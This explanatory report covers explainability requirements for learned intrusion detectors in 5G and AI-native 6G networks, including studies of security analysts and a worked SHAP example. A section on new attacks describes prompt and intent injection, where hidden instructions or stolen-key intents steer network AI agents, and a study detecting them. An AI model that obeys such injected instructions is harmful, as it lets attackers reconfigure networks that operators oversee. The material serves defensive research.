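# Explainability requirements for machine-learning intrusion detection in 5G and AI-native 6G networks

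## What is a learned intrusion detector, and what would AI-native 6G change?

An intrusion detection system monitors a network for signs of attack. Mobile operators need one because a mobile network is a large computer network, and much of the 5G core (the part that authenticates subscribers, sets up their connections and routes their data) runs as software on general-purpose servers. Some of these systems now include a learned detector, which is a model trained on recorded data to label traffic or signalling as benign or as an attack. When the detector labels something as an attack, it raises an alert, which goes to an analyst in the operator's security centre or straight to an automated system.

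Many learned models output only a label. In *A Survey on XAI for 5G and Beyond Security*, Senevirathna, La and colleagues (2025) criticize earlier surveys of learned 5G security for focusing on accuracy and covering accountability much less. They look to fill this gap with explainable AI (XAI), methods for making a model's decisions understandable to people.

### Signatures, anomalies and trained classifiers

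The oldest way to detect intrusions relies on hand-written rules and involves no machine learning. An engineer studies an attack and writes down a pattern that identifies it, called a signature, such as a byte sequence in a packet or a limit on how many requests one sender may make per second. Software then compares traffic with a list of these signatures. The rule that fired explains each alert. However, this method misses attacks that nobody has written a rule for, and it may miss known attacks with small changes.

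In anomaly detection, engineers train a model on traffic they believe to be harmless, measure how far new traffic departs from it, and raise an alert when the difference exceeds a threshold. A common design is the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. After training on normal traffic, it reconstructs normal traffic well and unfamiliar traffic badly, so the reconstruction error serves as an anomaly score. This approach can detect previously unseen attacks, but it also flags a lot of traffic that is unusual but harmless.

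A classifier learns from labelled examples of normal and attack traffic. It tends to do well on attacks that resemble those in its training data and worse on others.

Detectors of either sort often work on flows rather than raw packets. A flow is a summary record of the packets exchanged between two endpoints over a period, and each quantity measured in it is a feature. The table shows two flows, with values invented for illustration. Both come from the link that a 5G core's session management function uses to instruct the user plane function. The session management function sets up and ends subscribers' data sessions, and the user plane function forwards their packets.

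| Feature | Ordinary flow | Session-deletion flood |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 60 s | 4.8 s |
| Packets to the forwarding function | 240 | 9,600 |
| Packets returned | 240 | 9,600 |
| Mean packet size | 210 bytes | 47 bytes |
| Mean gap between packets to the forwarding function | 250 ms | 0.5 ms |
| Session-deletion requests | 30 | 9,600 |

In the flood, someone orders the forwarding function to delete 2,000 sessions a second. A signature with a limit of 500 deletions a second would fire. An anomaly detector would give the flow a high score if nothing in its training data came close to that rate. A classifier trained on labelled floods might have learned that very short gaps between very small packets indicate an attack.

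All three could also be wrong. An operator who takes a control server out of service for maintenance may release thousands of sessions within seconds, and the flow would look much like the right-hand column. The maintenance schedule would show that the releases were planned, but it is not one of the six features.

### Where detectors sit in a mobile network

What a detector can observe depends on its place in the network. In the radio access network (the base stations and the equipment that controls them), a typical attack is the false base station, a transmitter that imitates the operator's own and lures nearby phones with a strong signal. Phones routinely report the cells they detect, so a cell that does not fit the operator's plan is a clue. Signalling, the exchange of messages that registers devices and manages their connections, is open to a registration flood, in which thousands of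 compromised devices ask to join the network at once and overload the function that admits them. In the user plane, which carries subscribers' own data, hijacked cameras or phones may flood a server on the internet with traffic. Inside the core, the session-deletion flood from the table cuts subscribers off from their data service while their phones still show a signal. This attack should be rarer than the others because the attacker must already be able to reach an internal interface.

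One natural place for a detector in present-day networks is the RAN intelligent controller (RIC), a component of the open radio access network that hosts control applications from different suppliers. According to *SoK*, a review of AI decision-making in network control (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), applications called xApps work in near real time, typically between 10 milliseconds and one second. They receive measurements from the radio equipment and send control commands back. Applications called rApps work above about one second and supply policy and background information. An xApp has to collect the data, communicate, decide, act and observe the effect within its time limit, so an explanation that takes half a second to compute would use up at least half of that limit.

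The other is the Network Data Analytics Function (NWDAF) of the 5G core. It collects data from the other core functions and returns statistics and predictions, for instance about devices that behave abnormally. *AI Agent Communications in AI-Native 6G Network* (2026) calls it a passive observer, which is fair because other functions decide what to do with its output.

### What "AI-native" means

6G may change that division of labour. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that sets the global framework for each mobile generation, calls 6G IMT-2030. Its *Framework and overall objectives of the future development of IMT for 2030* (2023) applies the term "AI-native" to both the air interface and the radio network. An AI-native air interface would use learned models for jobs that hand-designed algorithms do today, such as estimating the state of the radio channel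 and decoding symbols. An AI-native radio network would offer automated services, and the document raises the possibility of networks that monitor, organise, optimise and heal themselves without human intervention. The wording is cautious throughout ("to some extent", "to the extent practicable"). The framework also envisages 6G as a computing platform for other people's AI applications, which has less bearing on intrusion detection.

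Research papers describe bolder changes. *Challenges and Opportunities in the Transition from 5G to 6G Networks* (2026), a review, cites surveys predicting that distributed learned models will run spectrum allocation, handovers between cells and anomaly detection, but it concludes that current AI frameworks are not yet good enough for large safety-critical deployments. *AI Agent Communications in AI-Native 6G Network* describes a successor to the NWDAF with AI agents that train models locally and carry out control policies themselves. Users or applications would describe the outcome they want (an intent) in ordinary language, and software would work out the configuration.

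That paper treats the successor as a feature of the 6G architecture, but 3GPP, the partnership of standards organisations that writes the detailed specifications for mobile networks, has not agreed to this. In a 2025 working draft, 3GPP was still asking how to represent AI agents in the core and how to define intent. Companies responded with 48 contributions, which a 3GPP summary merged in February 2026. In May, according to ABI Research's *3GPP Formalizes Two Competing Architectural Directions for AI in the 6G Core*, the architecture working group advanced two rival designs for parallel study. One, whose backers include China Mobile, Huawei and ZTE, would place agent-based functions inside the core, where they would receive intents and call the existing functions as tools. The other, from a group that includes Nokia, Ericsson, AT&T and Deutsche Telekom, would keep the core functions "deterministic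 and AI-free" and connect a separate AI domain to them through a translator. SK Telecom backed both designs.

The two camps did agree that every AI-driven action must pass through a control layer that the operator governs, and that the operator must be able to override the AI or switch it off. This matters for explanation because the override is of little use to an operator who cannot tell when to use it.

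### How far 6G has got

As of late 2026, 6G is still being studied. 3GPP (2026) reported in a webinar that its study of 6G use cases was approved in March and that AI was among the most heated topics. *3GPP approves timelines for Release 21* (IEEE ComSoc, 2026) reports that in June, 3GPP had 14 6G studies in progress and approved the first of its radio studies, on scenarios and requirements. Microwave Journal lists the main study of the radio technology as ongoing. As of 20 October, the AI architecture for the 6G core was also unsettled, and the core's timeline was getting shorter (Tomás, 2026).

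The schedule for 6G is more settled than its design. According to IEEE ComSoc's *PRELIMINARY DRAFT NEW ITU-R WP 5D REPORT* (2026), ITU expects to approve its technical requirements and evaluation rules in December 2026 and will accept proposals for radio technologies from February 2027 to February 2029. 3GPP plans to finalize the architecture of Release 21, its first set of 6G specifications, in June 2028 and the detailed protocols in December 2028. ITU expects deployment in some countries from around 2030.

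Nobody has measured an intrusion detector on a working 6G network, so researchers rely on 5G testbeds, public datasets and simulation. How well these results carry over depends on which core design operators adopt. Omdia (2026), an analyst firm, expects most early 6G deployments, in roughly 2029 to 2031, to use an evolved 5G core. If that is right, a finding about session-deletion floods in a 5G testbed should remain useful for years. Research on networks run by AI agents has no comparable 5G system to build on, and few measurements exist. Li and colleagues reviewed 139 groups of papers on semantic and intent-based decision-making for networks. In 50 of them, the authors claim that their system fits a control loop or time budget, but in only four do they support the claim with a measurement that matches it.

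### An attack on the network's instructions

AI-native designs also introduce attacks that 5G detectors did not need to detect. *Towards Resilient and Autonomous Networks* (2026) outlines a 6G network in which all agents derive their behaviour from one shared foundation model, a large general-purpose model that takes instructions in natural language. A weakness in that model would affect every agent, and an attacker could hide instructions inside an innocent-looking input. *Enhancing Secure Intent-Based Networking with an Agentic AI* (2026), from the EU project MARE, lists malicious intent injection among the vulnerabilities that language models add to intent-based networks.

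*Intent injection attacks are a new worry for AI-native 6G networks* (Markovic, 2026) describes an attacker who uses a stolen access key to submit intents that pass as routine updates, which the system then turns into network policy. Stolen keys are an old problem, but software that accepts a description of an outcome and chooses the settings itself is new. A network whose engineers write every configuration by hand does not have this weakness. Researchers at the University of Ottawa and Nokia Bell Labs have tried to detect intent injection attacks.

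The team built its own dataset of 1,100 intents, partly with the help of a language model. For the attacks, they wrote 20 base intents and nine variants of each. In one variant, a rule that discards traffic and logs that it did so becomes a rule that sends the traffic nowhere and logs less. To model ambiguity, they then relabeled 40 malicious intents as benign and 90 benign ones as malicious. If the 20 base intents and their variants are the only attacks in the set, 250 intents are labeled malicious, and more than a third of those were originally labeled benign.

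With labels like these, the content of a single request is of limited help. A simple filter built on 88 suspicious terms caught about 10% of the malicious intents. The researchers therefore relied on timing. They arranged the malicious intents in four patterns (a fixed average pace, random scatter, speeding up, slowing down), and their detectors judged runs of up to six consecutive requests. A detector trained on labelled examples caught between three-quarters and 96% of the runs that contained a malicious request, depending on the pattern. A detector trained only on normal activity caught the most of any method in three of the patterns, but missed about a third of the fixed-pace runs. An earlier detector that judges one request at a time flagged roughly 50% to 60% of the malicious cases.

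These results are encouraging for a first attempt, but I would not read much more into them, because the researchers chose the timing patterns themselves and a real attacker could choose others. The reviewer also has to sort through up to six requests for each flagged run. The researchers list explanation methods as future work.

### Interpretable models and explanations added afterwards

There are two ways to produce a verdict that people can understand. The more direct is to use an interpretable model, such as a small decision tree, whose workings a person can follow from input to output. For the flood in the table, the tree might check whether the mean gap is below 5 milliseconds, then whether more than half of the packets to the forwarding function are deletion requests, and classify the traffic as an attack if both are true. Those two tests are the entire computation behind the verdict.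 Models become harder to follow as they grow, and nobody can follow a forest of 500 trees even though it consists only of simple tests.

The other route is post-hoc explanation, in which engineers leave the opaque model as it is and run a second procedure on it after training. The most common kind in this field is feature attribution, which gives each feature a score for its part in the output. Another kind is the surrogate model, a simple model trained to imitate the opaque one. Unlike the tree's two tests, which are the steps the tree actually follows, a post-hoc explanation can be wrong about how the model reached its output. The tree's answer may still be wrong, as the maintenance case shows.

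An explanation can also cover either a single verdict or the whole model, and the two can differ sharply. Suppose a detector watches the entire core, where most flows contain no deletion requests. Averaged over a month of traffic, the count of deletion requests would hardly matter, so a ranking of the model's most important features would put it near the bottom. Yet that count alone may have triggered the alert about the flood. An analyst who consulted only the ranking would investigate the wrong features, and an engineer who studied only the alert would learn little about how the detector treats the rest of the traffic.

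An explanation of an intent detector's verdict also has to show whether one of the six requests was suspicious in itself or the alert came from the spacing between them, because a reviewer would block a single request in the first case and suspend the access key in the second.

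## What do the people who handle alerts need from an explanation?

A reviewer deciding whether to block a single request or suspend an access key is choosing a response. This is one of five tasks for which people at an operator might consult an explanation, and an explanation that suits one task can be useless for another, as with the session-deletion flood in the 5G core.

An analyst first looks at each new alert and decides whether to close it or investigate further. A note that the sending server is down for planned maintenance would be enough to make that decision.

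If the alert is still unresolved, the analyst investigates to find out what happened, including which server sent the commands, when the activity started, and who lost service. A list of influential features helps only if it leads the analyst to the right log entries.

The analyst then needs to know which response would stop the attack and what else it would disrupt. Disconnecting the server would end the flood, but it might also cut off every subscriber that the server manages, so limiting deletion requests may be better.

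Engineers decide whether to accept a detector before it goes into service and again whenever they retrain it. They want to know whether it has learned something about attacks or only something about the test network, and they need explanations of many verdicts to find out.

Finally, someone has to justify to managers or regulators, perhaps months later, why the network cut off a subscriber or why an analyst closed an alert. That person needs a record of what the detector reported and what the analyst knew at the time. Some of these duties are legal.

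### Why sorting dominates

Analysts spend most of their effort sorting real alerts from false ones because attacks are rare. A learned detector tested on 5G traffic wrongly flagged 37 of 95,833 benign flows, or 0.039%. If an operator's detector had the same error rate and saw a billion benign flows a day (an illustrative figure), it would raise about 386,000 false alerts a day. If it also caught 1,000 real attack flows, about one in 387 alerts would be real. An analyst who spent one minute on each alert would need more than 800 eight-hour shifts to get through one day's alerts.

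The estimate is rough. It is based on only 37 errors, so chance alone could put the daily number of false alerts anywhere from about 270,000 to 530,000, and live traffic will differ from test traffic in ways that a test set cannot reveal. Security centres also group related flows before anyone looks at them. If grouping cut the false alerts by a factor of 1,000, analysts would face 386 a day, which a team could handle. But the 1,000 attack flows might all belong to one flood and be grouped into a single alert, in which case only one alert in 387 would be real, the same proportion as before grouping.

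*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (a 2026 survey) lists several shortcuts that analysts take under odds like these: they suppress whole categories of alerts, skim by severity, and rely too heavily on the severity scores that their tools assign. An attacker who knows this can hide among the alerts that nobody opens. So an explanation used for sorting alerts mostly has to help analysts dismiss false ones quickly without also dismissing a real one.

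### Many false alerts are not the detector's mistake

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 in seven security centres, five of them in the UK. Five of the centres were in the security sector, one in aerospace and one in defence. The title comes from a lead analyst who put the share of false alerts at 99%. When the interviewers asked what that meant, they found that most such alerts were what one interviewee called benign triggers, in which the detection rule worked as its author intended but the activity it matched was legitimate.

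One centre had a customer that sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. Every sale set off an alert because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to destroy data. Another team investigated why a customer's traffic had disappeared on a Friday and found that the customer kept different working days.

The planned maintenance that looks like a session-deletion flood is also a benign trigger. Feature attribution can't help the analyst tell it from a real flood, because an attribution method scores only the inputs that the detector received, and the maintenance schedule is not among them. For both, it would probably give high scores to the tiny gaps between packets and the number of deletion requests. A better attribution algorithm wouldn't solve this, since both explanations could already be perfectly faithful to the model.

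Alahmadi and colleagues found that analysts want explanations. Their interviewees complained about commercial tools that describe each alert in one sentence and keep the detection logic secret. They had a higher opinion of the rules they had written themselves for their own network. The researchers concluded that alerts should be reliable, explainable, open to the analyst's own reasoning, rich in context and adaptable to each site. However, the complaints are mostly about hand-written signatures, and only two of the 20 survey respondents used tools based on machine learning.

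A signature explains an alert only to someone who can read it. If the vendor hides the signature, or the colleague who wrote it years ago has since left, the analyst may understand the alert no better than one raised by a neural network.

### What practitioners say they want

For *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023) asked 18 practitioners what they need from explanations of machine-learning models. Seven were managers and only two had the title of security analyst; the others were engineers, developers, researchers and a penetration tester. According to the supplementary material, seven did intrusion detection as part of their work and four did alert analysis.

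The interviewers described four kinds of explanation: the features that most influenced a verdict, a confidence score, similar past cases, and the history of the file or address. Each appealed to 14 to 16 of the 18 interviewees. Ten interviewees wanted explanations to check whether the model was right. Nine wanted to understand the security event itself, and nobody mentioned the confidence score for this purpose. Mink and colleagues observe that researchers have worked mainly on the first goal and much less on the second.

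A manager made the same complaint: "ML for most people is like a check engine light". The driver still has to find out what is wrong. This manager wanted to know which addresses and ports to block, but also thought it risky for a tool to recommend specific actions. Another manager saw little need for recommendations because the centre already had playbooks (approved procedures for each type of incident), and a tool's advice might contradict them.

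One of the interviewees, an engineer, feared that a wrong explanation would persuade an analyst to close an alert about a real attack. Others expected the extra information to overwhelm them. The interviewees disagreed about confidence scores. One manager would have sent every verdict below 70% to a person for manual checking, while a researcher said that a 72% score makes security people nervous because they want to be either right or wrong. Only four of the 18 said that resistance to attackers affected their choice of tool, which is surprising because attackers try to evade detectors.

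Most of these people were judging an idea. Only three had ever seen highlighted features in a security tool.

### What happened when analysts got an explanation tool

*Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2022) describes a study at Sandia National Laboratories in the US that gave 11 analysts feature attributions during their ordinary work. The analysts were sorting suspicious files, such as PDFs, rather than network flows. A learned classifier gave a verdict on each file, and the new tool showed the ten most influential features in a bar chart. The tool calculated them with TreeSHAP, an attribution method for models made of decision trees. The researchers logged clicks for 36 days before introducing the tool and 43 days after.

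Over the whole period the classifier raised 2,834 alerts, and the analysts promoted 17 of them to events that needed deeper study. They opened an older explanation display in two of the nine events before the change, and the new one in two of the eight events after it. The researchers also sent all 11 analysts a questionnaire about trust, and one replied.

Nyre-Yu and colleagues regard the deployment as a failure for incident handling and give three reasons. The chart was in a separate program from the one where analysts recorded their decisions. Some analysts had missed the training session. Most importantly, several detection tools examined each file and analysts could look at the file themselves, so finding out why one tool had flagged it was not the quickest way to reach a decision. Analysts still agreed with the classifier in 15 of the 16 events where it gave a definite verdict.

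I put limited weight on four openings. The count also leaves out the 2,817 alerts the analysts did not promote, where nearly all the sorting took place.

The researchers then interviewed the model's three maintainers, who were more interested. Maintainers look for wrong predictions, add new examples and retrain the model, so they have a reason to ask how it works. All three wanted a confidence score and said it was hard to judge the verdict without one. They also understood feature names such as "pdf_text_keyword_view", which an analyst who does not know the model may not understand. The tool was more useful to the people who accept or reject models than to the alert analysts who had been given it.

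### Should analysts get evidence instead?

If analysts sort alerts by looking at other sources, the money may be better spent on those sources. Two field studies from 2026 address this question.

Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, tested 12 analysts at a security operations centre (SOC) in the German-speaking region of Europe. Each had 30 minutes to decide whether the alerts in six real past cases from that centre were true or false, and to write down why. They could use their usual tools and databases but no AI. They got 60 of 72 decisions right, but four of the six cases were false alarms, so always answering "false" would have got 48 right. Only 22 of the 60 correct decisions came with a correct reason.

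All 12 analysts recognised a scheduled vulnerability scan as harmless, and eight explained it properly, because the internal asset database listed the scanning server. Eleven also judged some unusual developer traffic correctly, but only one could explain why. Some participants merely copied the alert's name into the explanation box. Many complained afterwards of missing information, but nearly all of what they asked for was in the logs or the asset database, and they had no way to find it in time.

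A timed writing test probably makes analysts look worse than they are, but the result still matters for the fifth task. An analyst who pastes in the name of an alert could just as easily paste in a list of feature scores, and a manager reading it would not understand the cause any better.

In *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers worked as analysts in a large university's security centre and built an assistant around a language model. For each ticket (the centre's file on an alert), the assistant looked up addresses, searched logs, identified the device and drafted a report. The researchers then offered it to experienced colleagues, six of whom used it on 108 tickets between late April and the end of July.

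Analysts hardly used the assistant at first. It reported its findings as text, and although the text was correct, one analyst insisted on repeating every query by hand. Analysts at this centre had always attached screenshots to their own reports, so the researchers made the software capture one of each page it consulted. The model could not make up these screenshots as it could text. Analysts had used the assistant on three tickets in the four weeks before this change, and they used it on 105 in the nine weeks after. The median overlap between the assistant's draft and the analyst's final report rose from 50% to 96.7%. Banstola's team say that three tickets are too few for a proper comparison, and some of the change may also have come from analysts getting used to the tool.

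The analysts trusted the assistant's evidence more than its judgement. They reused some or all of the drafted text in 91% of tickets, but kept the verdict in 67% and the recommended action in 69%. Of the 40 alerts that the assistant called uncertain, analysts closed 26 as benign. Of those, 15 were benign triggers caused by a type of internet tunnel that students at this university often set up on their own devices. The analysts knew this, but the assistant had no way to look it up.

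Analysts asked the assistant for more evidence on six tickets and for an explanation on one. The interface already displayed every reasoning step and query as the assistant worked, so analysts may have cared about explanations but had all they wanted. Banstola and colleagues also measured what analysts filed, which may not always have been correct.

*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) holds that an explanation counts only if it connects to evidence that people can inspect, fits the reader's role and states its limitations. On this view, an explanation without such evidence does not count, even if it is easy to understand.

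Explanations can help analysts find the evidence behind an alert. The university's assistant could take a screenshot of a reputation service's page, but no outside service lists whether a flow inside a 5G core is malicious. The evidence is in the raw record, and an analyst has to know which part of it to read. An attribution that ranks the number of deletion requests first can send the analyst straight to those requests, the server that issued them and its maintenance schedule. The wording of the explanation also matters. *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* (2026) suggests telling an administrator that a camera contacted an unusual number of destinations, rather than that a normalised feature has a high weight.

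Context also does not help an engineer decide whether to accept or reject a detector, because asset databases do not record whether a model has learned the wrong thing.

### Telecom staff are missing from these studies

None of these studies is set in a mobile operator's security centre. Sandia's analysts worked for a large organisation's internal team, Moosmann's for a centre that monitors offices and industrial equipment, and Banstola's for a university. Mink's interviewees came from a mix of organisations, so one or two may have worked in telecoms. The same may be true of the 25 practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026). Most of them valued language models for repetitive work such as writing reports, but a majority rejected them for detection and incident analysis. Their main worry was that colleagues would rely on the models too much.

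How much of what is known about enterprise analysts applies to mobile networks is a matter of judgement. Analysts in both settings are surely short of time and need local knowledge, which in a mobile network includes maintenance schedules, cell plans and the habits of roaming partners. But an enterprise analyst can often open a suspicious file or call the owner of a laptop. An analyst who watches signalling between core functions has no such file to open, and may depend more on an explanation of what triggered the alert.

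When the telecom industry discusses trust, it mostly talks about control and proof. For example, both camps in the dispute over the 6G core insisted on an override. Pearce (2026), in *Autonomous networks are one thing*, a November article for the trade publication TelecomTV, asks how much autonomy operators can safely give an agent if they cannot prove what it did, why, and whether it stayed within its limits. According to the article, the industry association TM Forum wants to "turn trust into proof". Most of this falls under the fifth task, where an auditor needs a reliable record of actions even more than an account of the model's reasoning.

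*Trustworthy AI for Telecom Systems*, a white paper from the network supplier Ericsson, recommends explanation for developers, testers and customers. Its main example is a learned agent that saves energy in the radio network. Engineers checked the agent with SHAP, the family of attribution methods that includes TreeSHAP, before it left the simulator. Once it was running in a customer's network, they used a second method, which summarises an agent's behaviour in plain sentences, to check that it did what they expected. Ericsson reports that this won the customer's trust, but it sells such systems and gives no measure of that trust. The example still fits the Sandia finding, because the people who used the explanations were deciding whether to accept a model.

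Ericsson also concedes that human approval is impractical where a system acts faster than people can follow. For those cases it recommends fixed, conventional code that checks and limits what the AI may do.

### Eight requirements and how to test them

Researchers who write about 6G add some requirements that analysts rarely mention. *Trustworthy, Explainable, and Sustainable Decentralized Intelligence for 6G Networks* (2026) recommends that operators be able to see why a detector flagged or cleared a flow, so that they can catch its errors early. It also calls for detection that is fast and consistent across several operators, and explanations would have to be fast and consistent too. *AI-Based KPI Prediction Methods in Future 6G Networks* (2026) covers forecasting network performance, not detecting attacks, but its advice applies here too. It recommends that each prediction come with its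 own uncertainty and that the explanation show which settings an operator could change.

The table combines these demands with the findings from security centres. The tests are proposals, and none of the studies above ran them as a set.

| An explanation should be | A test an operator could run | Who asks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Replace the top-ranked features with values typical of benign traffic. The detector's score should fall much further than when the same number of random features change. | Practitioners, who fear being misled (Mink and colleagues), and researchers |
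| Stable | Explain one alert ten times, then explain copies of the flow with slightly different timing. Count how often the top three features stay the same. | Researchers |
| Short | Give analysts a batch of alerts with known answers and a realistic time limit. Compare their accuracy with three reasons per alert and with ten. | Practitioners (Mink and colleagues) |
| Possible under the protocol | Run every feature value that the explanation proposes through a protocol checker. Report the share that a real device could send. | Researchers |
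| Timely | At peak load, measure the delay between alert and explanation. Report the slowest 1% and compare it with the time available for a decision. | Practitioners, who want to save time (Mink and colleagues), and researchers |
| Tied to an action | Count the explanations that lead to a step in the playbook. Replay the traffic with that step in place and see whether the attack stops. | Practitioners (Mink and colleagues) and researchers (*AI-Based KPI Prediction Methods in Future 6G Networks*) |
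| Accompanied by confidence | Collect the alerts with a confidence of about 90% on live traffic. About nine in ten should turn out to be real. | Practitioners (Nyre-Yu and colleagues) and researchers (*AI-Based KPI Prediction Methods in Future 6G Networks*) |
| Protected from tampering | Let a test team alter attack traffic so that the alert still fires but the explanation changes. Record how often they succeed, and check stored explanations against signed copies. | Mainly researchers |

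The protocol requirement concerns explanations of what would have had to be different for the alert not to fire. Suppose the explanation for the session-deletion flood were that the model would have classified the flow as benign if its mean packet size had been 30 bytes. No such flow can exist, because the headers of a single deletion request take up 44 bytes. The model's arithmetic would be correct, but the analyst would learn nothing about the network.

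Some requirements conflict, such as brevity and completeness. If a detector bases a decision on 40 features that each contribute a little, any list of three will leave out most of what the model computed. The short list is probably better for sorting alerts, as long as the analyst can open the full one. An engineer deciding whether to accept the detector should start with the full list.

Tying explanations to actions can also reward explanations that teach people, including attackers, how to evade the detector. If the detector reacts to short gaps between packets, an attacker could avoid an alert by slowing down slightly. The test in the table therefore replays the traffic and checks whether the attack stops, rather than only whether the alert disappears.

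The confidence score is the requirement with the broadest support, but it is easy to get wrong. If the detector that wrongly flags 0.039% of benign flows caught every attack, 99.96% of its alerts would be real on a test set with equal numbers of benign and attack flows, and a score calibrated on that set would be close to 100%. On the illustrative billion flows a day, alerts with that score would be real only 0.26% of the time. Engineers therefore have to calibrate the score on the traffic mix that analysts face, which requires knowing which alerts were real in at least a sample of live ones.

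## How is a feature attribution computed, and what does it tell an operator?

Feature attribution methods divide a detector's score among the measurements that went into it, which gives an analyst a hint of where to look in the traffic. A well-calibrated confidence score gives only the odds that an alert is real. The most common way of dividing the score comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 how to split a team's winnings fairly when some players contribute more than others and some do well only together.

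### Dividing a score among features

Imagine a flood detector with three features: the number of unanswered connection requests (A), the packet rate (B) and the time-to-live (C), a counter in each packet that every router lowers by one so that lost packets eventually disappear. The detector gives a suspicious flow a score of 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who knew none of the three values would expect a score of 0.10. Knowing only A would raise the expectation to 0.50, knowing only B would raise it to 0.30, and knowing both would raise it to 0.90. C never changes it. (The numbers are illustrative.)

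The packet rate's contribution to the score depends on the order in which the features become known. It adds 0.20 if it becomes known before feature A, but 0.40 if it becomes known after. The Shapley value is the average of its contributions over every possible order.

| Order in which the features become known | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
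| C, A, B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |

The averages add up to 0.80, which is the distance from the expected score (0.10) to the actual one (0.90).

The general formula groups the orders by the set S of features that are already known when feature i arrives:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

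Here n is the number of features, v(S) is the expected score when only the features in S are known, and the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. For A, the possible sets are the empty set, {B}, {C} and {B, C}, with shares of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. A's attribution is 1/3 × 0.40 + 1/6 × 0.60 + 1/6 × 0.40 + 1/3 × 0.60 = 0.50.

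Shapley values don't show how much of a score comes from features occurring together. A alone adds 0.40 and B alone adds 0.20, but together they add 0.80. Shapley's method splits the extra 0.20 equally, giving A 0.50 and B 0.30. An analyst who sees only those two values can't tell that a quarter of the total depended on the combination. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) describes an extension that lists such joint effects separately, but it produces a table of numbers instead of a short list.

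*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP and proved that, among methods that explain an output by adding up one number per feature, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The numbers add up to the output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's number never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. This is a strong argument for Shapley's averaging, but the proof takes v(S), the value assigned to each subset of features, as given. Most of the practical difficulty is in obtaining that value.

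### What does it mean not to know a feature?

A detector built for three inputs cannot run on two, so Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's average output over inputs that share the known values. Because that average is hard to estimate, they usually treat the features as independent and fill in the missing values from other flows, called the background data.

The toy numbers fit a background of quiet flows, which have few unanswered requests and a low packet rate. The detector then outputs 0.10 for a quiet flow, 0.50 when only the unanswered requests are high, 0.30 when only the packet rate is high, and 0.90 when both are high. The table shows how the attribution changes with the background for the same detector and flow.

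| Background data | Expected score | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet flows | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Busy-hour flows (high packet rate, few unanswered requests) | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Half quiet flows, half port scans (many unanswered requests, low packet rate) | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

All three rows are correct. A high packet rate is normal in busy-hour traffic, so it gets no attribution against that background. When half the background is port scans (probes that look for open services), unanswered requests are common and the packet rate gets the largest attribution. An operator who wants to know why a flow stands out on a given link at a given hour therefore needs background data from that link and hour, and should store the choice of background with the explanation.

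Research datasets make poor backgrounds for this purpose. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani (2025), in *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection*, trained one of their detectors on 5G-NIDD, a public dataset of 5G testbed traffic. Attacks made up 61% of the training flows, so an average over that data is far from normal traffic.

Treating features as independent causes another problem. The session-deletion flood sent 9,600 packets in 4.8 seconds. If the software replaces the flood's mean gap between packets with the ordinary flow's 250 milliseconds and leaves the other features unchanged, it creates a flow that should have lasted 40 minutes but took less than five seconds. No flow like this appeared in the training data, so part of the attribution reflects the detector's response to impossible input.

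The alternative is to average only over background flows that resemble the explained flow in the known features. This avoids impossible flows but can give credit to a feature that the detector ignores. Suppose half the background flows are quiet, with a time-to-live (C) of 128, and the other half are floods just like the explained flow, with a time-to-live of 64. Knowing that the time-to-live is 64 is then enough to identify the flow as a flood, which raises the expected score from 0.50 to 0.90. Knowing A or B alone has the same effect, so the three features split the 0.40 increase equally and each gets 0.13. With independent filling, A gets 0.25, B gets 0.15 and C gets nothing.

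Both answers are valid. An engineer who wants to know what the detector uses should choose independent filling, because C has no effect on the output. Averaging over similar flows is better for finding which measurements carry information about the verdict, whether or not the detector uses them.

### Approximations, and an exact method for trees

The toy example has only eight sets of features to evaluate, but real detectors have far more. *Evaluating Standard Feature Sets Towards Increased Generalisability and Explainability* (Sarhan, Layeghy and Portmann, 2021) compares two common ways of describing flows, one with 43 features and the other with 83. Even 43 features have 8.8 trillion possible sets.

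Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose method, Kernel SHAP, evaluates a sample of these sets and fits a weighted linear regression to the results. The weights are largest for sets that contain almost none or almost all of the features, and the fit must reproduce the expected score and the actual score exactly. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights the regression coefficients are the Shapley values. In the toy example, a regression over all eight sets returns 0.50, 0.30 and 0. The regression is only a summary, however, and it predicts 0.60 for a flow where only A is known, when the actual figure is 0.50. If the software uses only a sample of the sets, two runs on the same alert can also give different attributions.

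TreeSHAP, an algorithm by Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, computes the Shapley values of decision-tree models exactly and in a reasonable time, without sampling. By default it needs no separate background flows. It walks down each tree and follows the flow's own branch wherever a test involves a known feature. Where the feature is unknown, it takes both branches and weights each by how much of the training data went that way. Users can choose independent filling instead. The averaging over orders is exact in either case, but the result still depends on how v(S) is estimated. If most of the training data are attacks, the default method's expected score will be unhelpful even though it is calculated exactly.

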